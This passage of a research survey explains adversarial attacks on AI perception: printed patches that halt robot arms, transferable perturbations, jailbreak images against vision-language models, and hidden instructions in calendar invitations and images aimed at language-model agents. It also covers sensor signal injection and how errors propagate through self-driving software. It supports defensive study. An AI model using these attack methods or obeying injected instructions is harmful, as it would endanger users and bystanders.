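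A printed patch can also hold a robot arm still. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), researchers placed one in view of a real arm's camera while the arm was putting a slice of bread in a basket. The arm moved to the position they had chosen and stayed there. It resumed when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the patch caused the stop, though the demonstration doesn't provide a success rate. In simulation, attacks without access to the model's internals reached success rates of 86.0%, or 79.3% with patches designed for physical use. The robot failed 39.5% of its tasks even with a harmless patch in view, so the optimised patches account for only part of those rates.

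CHAI had much less success with a patch. On LLaVA, a vision-language model that writes out its reasoning, a patch covering 5.5% of the picture raised the rate of dangerous landing choices from 0% to 10%, and one covering 64% raised it to only 40%. CHAI suggests that step-by-step reasoning makes a patch less effective, although the model, task and method all differed from those in the tests on robot arms.

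### Patches made on other models

An attacker who can't inspect the robot's model can prepare the patch on a different model, and some patches transfer because robot models respond to images in similar ways. The patches from the 2024 study often looked like the joints of a robot arm. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) uses this deliberately, with a patch that disturbs the model's estimate of where its own arm is. A patch made on one model, UniVLA, had an average success rate of 64.35% against two others, OpenVLA and CronusVLA. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) also report that a single patch can work across models, tasks and camera positions.

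Developers built both UniVLA and OpenVLA on the same public vision-language model, Prismatic-7B. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could attack a robot using only that parent model. They made their patches without using any robot model. The patches covered 5% of the image and appeared at random positions.

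OpenVLA completed 68.75% of its simulated tasks without a patch, 49% with a patch of random noise, and between 33% and 41% with patches of the same size optimized on the model it was built from. More than half of the loss therefore came from having any patch in the camera's view, and the optimization accounted for the remaining 8 to 16 percentage points. The optimized patches did the most damage in tasks that required locating an object precisely. They had almost no effect on some robot models, either because later training had changed too much of the original model or because those models compute each movement in several rounds, which smooths out the disturbance.

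An attacker who can query the target doesn't need a parent model. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how to make patches using only a driving model's answers. In each round, a program tries 20 random changes to the patch, each in both directions, and moves the patch towards those that worked best. Making one patch takes 150 rounds, or about 6,000 queries (150 × 20 × 2).

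## Why the same methods work on different models and in different domains

Some of the patches that misdirected robots also worked on models the attackers had not used to make them. Researchers can test for this kind of transfer by giving both models the same altered input. The procedure for designing the patches came from research on photographs. Reusing a method on a new kind of input needs separate evidence, because the attacker has to compute a new perturbation. For example, attackers can adapt the procedure used to design a stop sign sticker to make a recording that fools a speech recognizer.

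### Directions that models share

Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of the panda image also gives a reason why perturbations transfer between models. As the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) summarises it, the direction of a perturbation matters most, and different models learn similar functions. In the earlier example of a classifier with 1,000 inputs, an aligned change shifted the score by 1.0 and a random one by about 0.03. If a second classifier's weights have the same size, and the same sign for 60% of the inputs, the change made for the first classifier pushes 600 inputs the right way and 400 the wrong way, which still shifts the second score by 0.2.

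Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how many such directions two models share. They looked for perturbations at right angles to one another, so that none was a variation of another. If a perturbation needs only a fraction α of the strongest one's effect to change the label, the near-linear approximation allows up to 1/α² perpendicular perturbations, or 25 when α = 0.2.

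On average, the team found 44 directions that fooled a simple network trained on handwritten digits, and 25 of them also fooled a deeper network. For two convolutional networks, a type widely used for images, the averages were only 15 and 2. The perturbations were also fairly large. In the first test, they were equivalent in size to changing every pixel by about 18% of the range from black to white.

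The team also located each model's decision boundary, the point where its label changes. In the direction of the attack, the surrogate's boundary was on average 1.64 units from the original digit, and the second network's boundary was only 0.32 units from the surrogate's. Adversarial training of the second network increased that gap to 0.63. An attacker who could move a digit by 5 units would usually cross both boundaries.

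Part of this similarity comes from the data. Tramèr and colleagues took the difference between the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7, and used it to shift each image towards the other digit. Computing this shift requires no model. People could still read the digits, but the accuracy of a linear model fell from 98.2% to 39%, and that of a convolutional network from 99.9% to 76%.

Two models can both be vulnerable without sharing a weakness, however. The team added a mark to two central pixels of each image, with opposite signs for a 3 and matching signs for a 7. A quadratic model can multiply the two pixels and identify the digit from the result, but a linear model can't. Before the team added the mark, more than 60% of attacks transferred between the two models. Afterwards, small changes could still fool each model, but changes that fooled one no longer fooled the other.

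### Learning from seemingly mislabelled images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that models share weaknesses because they learn the same real patterns, including some that people don't notice. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

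E[ y·f(x) ] > 0

which means that it tends to point to the correct label. It is robust if it remains useful after the worst permitted change:

E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not. An attacker can reverse the useful features that are not robust.

To test this, the team altered photographs slightly so that an ordinary classifier mislabeled each one, and then stored the wrong label as the correct answer. The wrong labels were either random or followed a fixed rule, such as always changing "dog" to "cat". A picture labeled "cat" might therefore still look only like a dog to a person. The team trained new classifiers on these pictures and tested them on ordinary photographs with their true labels.

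| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most convincing, because a classifier that had learned from the visible dogs would call every dog a cat and score close to zero. The tested classifier must have learned its correct answers from the perturbations, so the perturbations contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

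To connect this to transfer, the team then trained five network designs on pictures altered to fool a sixth network, ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also the ones that, after ordinary training, were fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. The explanation predicted this trend, though five designs are too few to confirm it.

Other researchers published replies in the journal *Distill*, several of which Ilyas and colleagues discuss. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other models and from which a new model could not learn to classify well. Such examples must have another cause, and Ilyas's team accepts that unnoticed features are not the only one. Gabriel Goh showed that some visible information leaks into the pictures with random labels and accounts for a small part of the accuracy of models trained on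 them. This doesn't affect the fixed-rule test, where relying on visible information would lead a model to the wrong answer. Goh also noted that, under the team's definition, a mixture of a robust feature and useless noise would count as a useful, non-robust feature. The team replied that classifiers trained on such mixtures could not have done well on ordinary photographs.

The claim that people can't understand these features is less certain. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that these features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones.

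A newer explanation concerns how networks store features. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) starts from the fact that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to overlap. For example, three features stored as directions in a plane can be spaced at most 120 degrees apart. At that spacing, raising one feature by 1 lowers the reading of each of the others by 0.5. An attacker can use this overlap to change one feature through the others, and models trained on similar data develop similar overlaps. The paper's evidence comes from artificial tasks in which the researchers controlled the overlap. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) adds experiments on ResNet18, a small image classifier, and concludes that overlap is at least one cause of adversarial examples.

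These explanations are compatible. Overlap describes how a network might become sensitive to a direction, and the mislabelled pictures show that some of those directions are useful for classification. All the explanations predict that attacks will transfer more between models that have learned similar things, and tests on speech and vision-language models can check that prediction.

### Speech recognizers

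*Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Karlekar et al., 2022) examined why an altered recording that made one speech recognizer produce an attacker's chosen phrase almost never did the same on another. Transfer had failed even between copies trained with identical data, settings and random starting values. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi et al., 2021) also found limited transfer between two recognizers of different designs.

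Abdullah and colleagues got a 0% success rate on DeepSpeech whatever they changed, so they built a much smaller recognizer for the spoken digits one to nine. They trained five copies, made 4,050 altered recordings and tested each recording on the other copies. They then changed one part of the design at a time and repeated the test.

| Design | Transfer of the chosen output |
|---|---|
| Original small recognizer | 42% |
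| Without hand-designed acoustic features | 60% |
| Without the recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording instead of a series of letters | 99% |
| 30 words instead of nine | 19% |
| Four digits in a row instead of one | 4% |

Much of the difference from image classifiers arises because a speech attack has to get every part of a phrase right, rather than a single label. If each digit transferred independently 42% of the time, four in a row would transfer about 3% of the time (0.42⁴), close to the measured 4%. For a 15-word sentence, the same calculation gives about two in a million.

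Abdullah and colleagues concluded that real recognizers would probably remain resistant to this kind of attack, because recognizers need large vocabularies and long outputs to be useful. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) had already suggested that the attacks also failed because their perturbations fitted one model too closely. It cites CommanderSong, an attack whose altered recordings transferred from the research recognizer Kaldi to one from iFlytek after its inventors made them more resistant to noise.

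*Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) soon contradicted the conclusion about real recognizers. The researchers tested recognizers that had first learned from large amounts of untranscribed speech, a method called self-supervised pretraining. They prepared 85 recordings on two surrogates and used a third to choose the best version of each. The target text scored between 50% and 81% on six other models pretrained on the same kind of data, but only 6% to 8% on four models without this pretraining.

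These scores measure how closely the transcript matched the attacker's text, word by word, not the share of recordings that produced the whole phrase, so they can't be compared directly with Carlini and Wagner's exact transcriptions or with the table above. The difference between the two groups is still large, and a controlled comparison within one family of models supported it. The team explains that pretraining makes different models learn overlapping features. Two models pretrained on different speech collections scored about 20%, which fits that explanation.

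Olivier and colleagues also found evidence that an attack fitted closely to the surrogate is less likely to transfer to other models. They randomly switched off parts of the surrogate during the optimization, a technique called dropout. Without dropout, the attack worked faster on the surrogate but no longer transferred.

### Images that work on one vision-language model

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer requests its developer meant it to refuse. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues optimized images to act as jailbreaks and tested them on more than 40 models with public weights. Every image worked on the model it was made for, but hardly any worked on another, even when the two models shared an image encoder or a language model. Optimizing an image on eight models at once did not help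 it work on others.

The exceptions were nearly identical models. Four had the same starting point, but three were trained on additional data. When the researchers made an image using the model without that data, its harmful answers scored about 87.5% for helpfulness. The same image raised the other three models' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. Optimizing on eight models closely related to a target brought the target's score near the maximum, except when the target had gone through an extra training stage. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that their failure to find transferable images does not show that none exist.

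Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proposed an explanation. Suppose a network first turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and then computes its output as w·φ(x). A second network can store the same information in rotated form and rotate its weights to match, so both always give the same output. Any change to x then affects both equally. But if an attacker adds a change directly to the list, the second network reads it in the wrong directions. For a random rotation, the average size of the effect, as a share of the effect on the first network, is about

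√(2/(πH))

With 4,096 numbers, this is 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to help the attacker as to hinder it.

Images are ordinary input, but attacks that use them may not transfer between vision-language models as other input attacks do. Many of these models use an adapter to convert the image into the internal form of a language model, and each adapter learns its own conversion. Gupta and colleagues therefore argue that an image resembles a direct change to the language model's internal numbers. Text is different because all the models share it.

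Their experiments support this. Jailbreak text optimized on two vision-language models sometimes worked every time on models not used in the optimization, though on some it never worked. Attacks that optimized the numbers after the adapter instead of the pixels also transferred. So did attacks on internal numbers between language models that the team had fine-tuned from one parent, Llama3-3B, and whose internal numbers remained closely aligned.

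This explanation is limited because real networks differ by more than a rotation, and the team studied only models with adapters. It also doesn't show when sharing a component is enough for an attack to transfer. AudioHijack's recordings often transferred between two Mistral models with the same audio encoder, while a shared image encoder made no difference in Schaeffer's tests. The two attacks used different media and had different goals, so we can't tell from these results which difference mattered.

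An attacker's best surrogate is therefore a model closely related to the target, such as one with the same pretraining. Without one, transfer rates measured between research models may be poor predictors of success against a commercial product, as the 6.67% success rate of printed patterns on commercial cars suggests.

### One objective for images, recordings and robots

Reuse depends on much less than transfer does, because the attacker starts again for each target. Most optimized attacks in the earlier sections fit a single objective:

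minimise over δ: E over T of [ L(f(T(x + δ)), y*) ] + λ·size(δ)

x is the original input, and δ is the perturbation. T is everything that happens to the input before it reaches the model, f is the model, and L measures how far its output is from y*, the output the attacker wants. The weight λ sets how strongly the program keeps δ small. When T can vary, this method is called expectation over transformation.

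| Part of the objective | Uploaded image | Recording | Robot's camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input, x | Pixel values | Sound samples | The scene in front of the camera |
| Perturbation, δ | Slight changes to many pixels | Quiet noise or added echo | A printed patch |
| Steps before the model, T | Resizing and compression | Compression, or playback through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone | Printing, distance, angle, light and the camera |
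| Limit on the change | Brightness steps | Loudness relative to the recording | Area and printable colours |
| Wanted output, y* | A label | A phrase or the start of a reply | A movement |

The procedure hardly changes between columns. Olivier and colleagues optimized their recordings with PGD, the method Mądry and colleagues had used on photographs. The steps that do change are the difficult ones. Playback and printing are physical processes, so the program needs a simulation of T, and an attack fails if the simulation leaves out something important. Audio tokens and other rounding steps have no usable slope, so AudioHijack had to substitute a smooth approximation.

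The objective also covers attacks on T alone. Xiao and colleagues hid a picture inside another image so that it appeared only when the image was shrunk. They needed no information about f, because T, here the shrinking step, turned one picture into the other.

Image-scaling attacks have a counterpart in audio. A recording with 48,000 samples a second can contain frequencies up to 24 kHz, but many speech models expect 16,000 samples a second. If a program converts the recording by keeping every third sample, the audio equivalent of nearest-neighbour scaling, a tone at 16.4 kHz becomes indistinguishable from one at 0.4 kHz, because at the lower rate, tones 16 kHz apart produce the same samples. An attacker could therefore shift speech from 0.3–3.4 kHz up to 16.3–19.4 kHz, where many adults hear little or nothing, and the conversion would return it to its normal pitch. The remedy is similar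 to the one for images. A proper converter first filters out everything above 8 kHz, so the attack could work only on a system whose filter is missing or poor.

### Signals a sensor was not meant to measure

An attacker can also add a false signal at the sensor. Barua and Al Faruque (2022), in *Sensor Security*, describe this with one formula for every kind of sensor:

output = k·g(s + s′)

The true signal is s, the attacker's is s′, g describes how the sensor responds and k is a constant. The sensor receives only the sum and can't separate its parts. Encryption doesn't help, because it protects the data only after the sensor has produced them.

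*Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2020) calls signals "out-of-band" if a sensor was never meant to measure them. Examples are ultrasound sent to a microphone meant for speech, infrared light sent to an ordinary camera, and radio waves picked up by a wire that acts as an antenna. A copied LiDAR pulse doesn't count, because the sensor is meant to receive such pulses.

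In an out-of-band attack, the signal must enter the circuit and then turn into something that looks like a measurement. The second step often depends on the same squared term that made ultrasonic commands possible. A slow sensor averages a fast oscillation v·sin(ωt) to zero, but if the circuit adds a small term a·(input)², the output also contains a constant a·v²/2. With a = 0.1 and v = 2, the reading is off by 0.2 for as long as the attack lasts.

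*PhantomLiDAR* shows how such a method can move to a new sensor. The attack varied the strength of a radio signal, much as DolphinAttack had done with ultrasound, and added more than 16,000 false points to one LiDAR sensor's output. Laser attacks had added fewer than 3,000 on the same model. The radio signal could also shut down some sensors by disturbing the internal parts that monitor for faults.

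Radio waves can disturb cameras too. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, describe two effects of interference with the cable between the sensor and the processor. Some pixel values change, which produces coloured dots. Whole rows can also go missing, and the software then assigns the wrong colours to the rows that follow, leaving stripes. The attacker doesn't need a clear view of the camera. In earlier studies, this interference sometimes lowered the performance of vision software by more than half.

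Many sensors already have some pixels under an opaque cover, which they use to measure how dark black should be. The team's defence checks these pixels. They should stay dark whatever the camera sees, so a bright one suggests an attack. If an attacker has a 90% chance of going unnoticed in each row and must alter 50 rows, the chance of going unnoticed in all of them is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This assumes the rows are independent, which is doubtful when one signal affects neighbouring rows. In the best case, the detector missed 2.7% of attacks at a setting where it also raised false alarms 2.7% of the time. The antenna was only 5 to 20 centimetres from the camera, so the test doesn't show how dangerous the attack is from across a street.

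### Pulsed light and HDR cameras

Visible light is what a camera is meant to record, yet it can still break an assumption in the camera's design. Many cameras take several pictures in quick succession with different exposure times and merge them, so that both bright and dark areas remain visible. This technique, a form of high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, works only if the lighting stays steady between exposures. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, disturbed it with a flashing light. If exposure b normally records X_b and the flashes add Q_b, the camera produces

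H( X₁ + Q₁, X₂ + Q₂, … )

where H is the manufacturer's secret merging process. One commercial sensor uses exposures of about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. A short flash can fall entirely within the longest of these, and the camera then has to merge pictures that contradict one another.

The team compared the attack with steady light and with random flashing, and counted frames that were at least 80% darker. These are four of the seven cameras in the main comparison:

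| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with random flashing |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera, without HDR | 1.0% | 6.3% |

The other three cameras produced no such frames, and some became brighter instead. The Wyze result is the clearest. Steady light and random flashing made its picture much brighter, but the timed flashes made it slightly darker than with no added light. In all ten trials with timed flashes, the camera switched on its own spotlight or infrared mode, which it never did in the comparison trials.

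HDR can't be the whole explanation, because about 30% of the frames from the camera without HDR were at least 50% darker than under random flashing. The cameras were 2 metres from the light in a dim room. In simulation, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres and nearly disappeared in daylight. In a test on a parked car, the driving program OpenPilot stopped displaying its planned path, but the team did not test how a moving car would respond.

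Domeke and colleagues also built a defence that discards an exposure inconsistent with the others before merging. It found the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and reduced the typical brightness error from 60% to 13%. They tested it on their own night-time HDR program because they could not change the software inside commercial cameras.

### Instructions through any channel

Language models share a weakness that attackers can exploit without a perturbation or a faulty sensor. If a model accepts text, images and sound, an attacker can put the same sentence in a calendar invitation, on a sign or in a recording. A filter that checks only incoming text will miss the sentence when it arrives as an image or sound.

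Readable instructions should also transfer better than optimized noise, because any model that can read a sentence gets the same message. The text that Zhao and colleagues hid in images did transfer to four commercial models, at least in very small copies. Burbano and colleagues did not test whether CHAI's signs transfer.

But some models are more likely than others to follow instructions they read. The notes beside the sorting robot, for example, worked far more often on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash than on Qwen3-VL-32B.

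## How far a false input carries into a system's actions

A method that fools many models may still have little effect on what the systems that use them do. For example, hidden text on web pages led an agent to take a harmful action in only 4% of cases, although the agent noticed the text far more often.

*SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) draws on 121 papers to trace sensor errors through the software of self-driving cars, ground robots and drones. Its System Error Propagation Graph has nodes for physical attacks, errors inside the vehicle's software, and physical consequences such as a collision. Each arrow between nodes has a condition that must hold for the error to spread. An arrow can start from two errors at once, for instance when the camera and the LiDAR must both miss a pedestrian.

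The conditions refer to six properties of an error. Precision is how exactly the attacker controls the error, continuity is how reliably it lasts from frame to frame, and intensity is how far it exceeds ordinary faults. The other three are the error's distance from the vehicle, whether the vehicle is moving, and whether the error changes over time. The ratings are coarse. For example, an attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames gets at most "medium" for continuity.

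### A fake car, step by step

In the team's worked example, an attacker uses a laser to make a LiDAR sensor report a car that doesn't exist. If the fake car appeared directly in front of the victim, the victim would brake. But it is difficult to fake an object within 5 metres of a modern sensor, so the team describes a longer route:

1. The laser adds points in the shape of a car some distance away, and the detector reports a vehicle. The fake has to appear in several scans, though not in every one.
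2. The software combines this report with the camera's picture of an empty road. The LiDAR reading has to prevail.
3. The tracker joins the detections into the path of one vehicle, so the fake has to move. The tracker then fills in the scans where the fake was missing, which raises continuity from medium to high.
4. The prediction software extends the path into the future. If the path leads in front of the victim, a fake car at medium distance becomes a conflict at close range.
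5. The planner orders hard braking, and the controller carries it out.

If one condition fails, the error stops there. Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider the tracking and prediction steps achievable with existing lasers. This applies mainly to older sensors that don't randomize their pulse timing.

### Main findings and twelve overlooked routes

Sensor fusion seriously hinders attacks on a single sensor, but researchers had tested only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization against a system that uses it. The study also found that attackers struggle to control an error precisely outdoors, sustain it over many frames and create it close to the vehicle. Some errors, such as a misread sign or a wrong prediction, cause harm only in carefully chosen traffic situations.

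Many researchers connect a detector, a tracker and a predictor and treat the result as a self-driving system, but real systems contain rules that this setup leaves out. In one published attack, objects placed around a parked car caused the prediction software to predict that the car would move. Baidu's Apollo does not make predictions for stationary cars, so this attack would probably fail against it.

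Two findings favour the attacker. Tracking and prediction can enlarge a small detection error, as in the worked example. An error in the vehicle's estimate of its own position can also spread to detection, prediction and planning, which all rely on that estimate.

To find overlooked attacks, the team looked for paths through the graph that no published attack had used, including new combinations of sensors and errors. It listed twelve and tried three on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives:

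| Error introduced | Result |
|---|---|
| A car labelled "motorcycle" for half a second | The tracker discarded the car's history, and the software stopped predicting its movement |
| LiDAR data delayed by one second | The combined detector missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead |
| The vehicle's own position shifted by less than 1 metre | The software predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards it |

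The team inserted these errors directly into the data instead of attacking a physical sensor, so the tests cover only the later part of each route. The tests also used recorded driving, so the car could not brake in response to an error. The other nine routes are untested proposals.

The graph also contains no probabilities, so it can show a possible route but not how often an attack would succeed. It depends on judgment too, since two experts drew each graph separately and then settled their differences. When 15 specialists each reviewed the graph of a paper they knew well, at least 90% rated it correct or largely correct on every point, but only 53% approved of how it handled uncertainty. The study leaves out vehicles controlled by foundation models or by a single network that turns camera images into steering, so it doesn't cover the drones and robot arms that followed signs and patches.

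### Multiplying the success rates

A rough estimate needs a success rate for each stage. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts. These numbers are invented for illustration:

- The system perceives the false input in 60 attempts.
- It believes half of those, or 30.
- It acts on a fifth of the 30, or 6.

The overall success rate is therefore

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.06, or 6%

This calculation is correct only if each rate refers to the attempts that passed the previous stage. Researchers often measure the stages separately, and multiplying those rates can give the wrong result. If half of all attempts succeed at each of two stages, the same half could succeed at both, giving an overall rate of 50%, or a different half could succeed at each, giving 0%.

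The 2023 simulation of printed stop signs shows how misleading an average success rate can be. Apollo's tracker drops an object only after missing it in six frames in a row. If an attack hides a sign in half the frames, independently each time, the chance of six misses in a row is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. If it hides the sign in 90% of frames, the chance is 53%. The effect on the car therefore depends on whether the attack works almost continuously before the car has to brake.

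Wang and colleagues redesigned one attack by changing only the mix of sign sizes used to optimize the pattern, to match what an approaching car's camera records. The detector's average miss rate rose only from 71.2% to 74.2%. But within the distances that mattered for braking, it rose from 33.1% to 54.7%, and the simulated car, which had never run the stop sign under the original attack, did so in nine of ten runs at 25 mph.

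An attack's effect also depends on the rest of the car. At 35 mph, another of the original attacks made the car run the sign in 20% of trials with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware.AI's. Both figures fell to zero when the car could brake harder. The detector's performance was the same in all of these tests.

### Feedback and memory

In a moving system, each action changes the next input, and this feedback can end an error. In *MirrorGuard*, Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) simulated a car turning past a roadside mirror, which made a false vehicle appear in the LiDAR data. Autoware stopped the car in all ten drives at each of two mirror angles, and in none with the reflection switched off. As the car approached, less of the false vehicle was visible, and the detector no longer classified it as a car, but only after the car had halted. The typical stop lasted 0.88 seconds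 at one of the angles, and no stop at either angle reached two seconds.

The team also ran a detector on real recordings of the mirror attack. It labelled the false object a car in only 13 of 216 scans, or 6%. But Autoware's planner stops for any obstacle in its path, whatever the label. With the largest mirror, other software turned the reflections into an obstacle close enough to the car's path to risk a stop in 41 of 85 scans. An estimate based only on the 6% would have missed this risk.

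Their defence works before either route begins. It looks for flat surfaces that could be mirrors and removes points that seem to lie behind them, where no direct pulse could have reached. It removed 96.31% of the false vehicle's points in the real recordings and prevented every stop in the simulation. However, suspicious points reach the driving software 0.73 seconds late, and a car at 30 km/h travels about 6 metres in that time.

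Other rules in a system can correct a model after it has been fooled. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) placed printed patches in a simulator and tested three driving programs from a public competition. Two of the programs compare the model's planned path with the next GPS point on the route and steer towards that point if the two differ too much. Some patches misled a model without producing the wrong movement. Attacks that stopped the car often worked on several programs, whereas attacks on the steering also had to get past each program's own rules.

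Feedback can also turn small early deviations into later failures, according to *ReasonBreak* (2026), a study of driving models that reason about what they see. Averaging the deviation over the whole drive can then understate the attack's success, while judging by a single bad moment can overstate it. The study therefore subtracts the deviation that occurs without an attack and counts the attack as successful only if the excess lasts for several consecutive steps.

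A system may correct a false input too late. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) simulated cars that share what their sensors detect. False data about a vehicle in the next lane caused needless braking on 9 of 12 roads, and the targeted car lost about half its speed within a second.

Memory can work for or against the attacker. A car that remembers a road sign is harder to fool by hiding the sign, but it will also remember a fake one. For a language-model agent, memory usually helps the attacker, because a malicious instruction can stay in the conversation. If each later turn gave it an independent 6% chance of success, the chance over ten turns would be

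1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.46, or 46%

The turns of a real conversation aren't independent. Once a model has detected the trick and refused, or missed it and complied, it may keep doing the same in later turns.

### The nine cases compared

The last column lists the furthest result that researchers or prosecutors documented, not the most that an attacker could achieve.

| Case | Point of entry | Attacker's access and knowledge | Would a person nearby notice? | What was tested | Last stage reached |
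|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes | Digital image | Can edit the image; knows the model, can query it or has a surrogate | Usually not | Research models | Wrong label |
| Image scaling | Uploaded image, during preprocessing | Supplies the image; knows or works out the scaling method | Not at full size | Commercial products | Calendar data sent to the attacker |
| Replaced camera feed | Between camera and face check | Controls the phone; has the victim's photo and details | No bystander involved | Crime | Companies registered and false invoices issued |
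| Printed patterns | Object in front of the camera | Can place or alter an object; knows the model or has a surrogate | Yes, but may take it for graffiti | Research models and commercial products | Commercial car began to accelerate or steered into the wrong lane |
| Ultrasound and laser commands | Microphone | Needs range or a clear line of sight; little knowledge of the speech model | Ultrasound usually not; laser spot possibly | Commercial products | Calls started and cars unlocked |
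| Altered recordings | Audio file | Supplies the recording; knows the model or a close relative | Audible, perhaps as echo | Research models and commercial agents | Unauthorised tool use |
| Calendar invitation | Text fetched by the assistant | Knows the victim's email address | Yes, if they read the entry | Commercial product | Window opened |
| False distances | LiDAR or stereo camera | Can place equipment or objects nearby; knowledge needed varies | Mirrors and stripes yes; LiDAR laser probably not | Commercial sensors and research vehicles | Needless braking; collision with an inflatable car |
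| Signs and patches for robots | Camera view | Can place a sign or patch; queries the model or knows its internals | Yes, but may not understand it | Research robots, some using commercial models | Robot arm stopped or failed its task |

The attacks that caused an action in a commercial product were often technically simple. The calendar attack used ordinary text, and the Shanghai group used a photograph they had bought and an animation app. In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab put stickers on the road that made a Tesla on Autopilot steer into the wrong lane. In 2020, McAfee researchers altered a speed-limit sign with tape, and a Tesla's cruise control began accelerating towards 85 mph. Optimized sign patterns took far more computation but caused only display errors in the tests on commercial cars described earlier. This comparison is uneven because researchers can observe a display more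 safely than a crash. Studies of image classifiers usually measure only the label because the classifier takes no further action.

Visible attacks aren't always easy to spot. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes patches on road signs that reflect headlights at night but look inconspicuous by day. Another attack uses flickering light that people can't see to put stripes in the camera's image.

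### When one success is enough

Systems that check the same fact repeatedly, as a car does with a stop sign, are best at tolerating brief errors. An image classifier that processes each upload only once can't correct an error with a later check. A face check is also a single decision, and its result lasts. After the Shanghai group had registered a company, it could issue invoices without defeating the check again for each one.

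Language-model agents can preserve an error in the conversation, in long-term memory or in an outside system. Correcting the agent later doesn't undo an email it has already sent. The harm from one successful attack therefore depends heavily on the agent's tools. The same hidden instruction might produce a bad summary in an assistant that can only write text, but leak private data from one that can read a calendar and send email without asking.

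A faster vehicle has less time to recover from a false input. Wang and colleagues also simulated a pedestrian wearing a patterned T-shirt designed by earlier researchers. With the detector YOLOv3, the car hit the pedestrian in none of ten runs at 25 mph, five at 30 mph and eight at 35 mph. The team used the same measured detection rates at every speed, so the additional collisions happened because the car needed more distance to stop.

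Even a brief error can cause harm if other people have to react to it. When Bouferroum and colleagues added a second car behind the one that stopped for the mirror image, the second car crashed into the first in all five attack drives. The first car's software would have recovered within two seconds, but the simulated driver behind it took 1.75 seconds to react.
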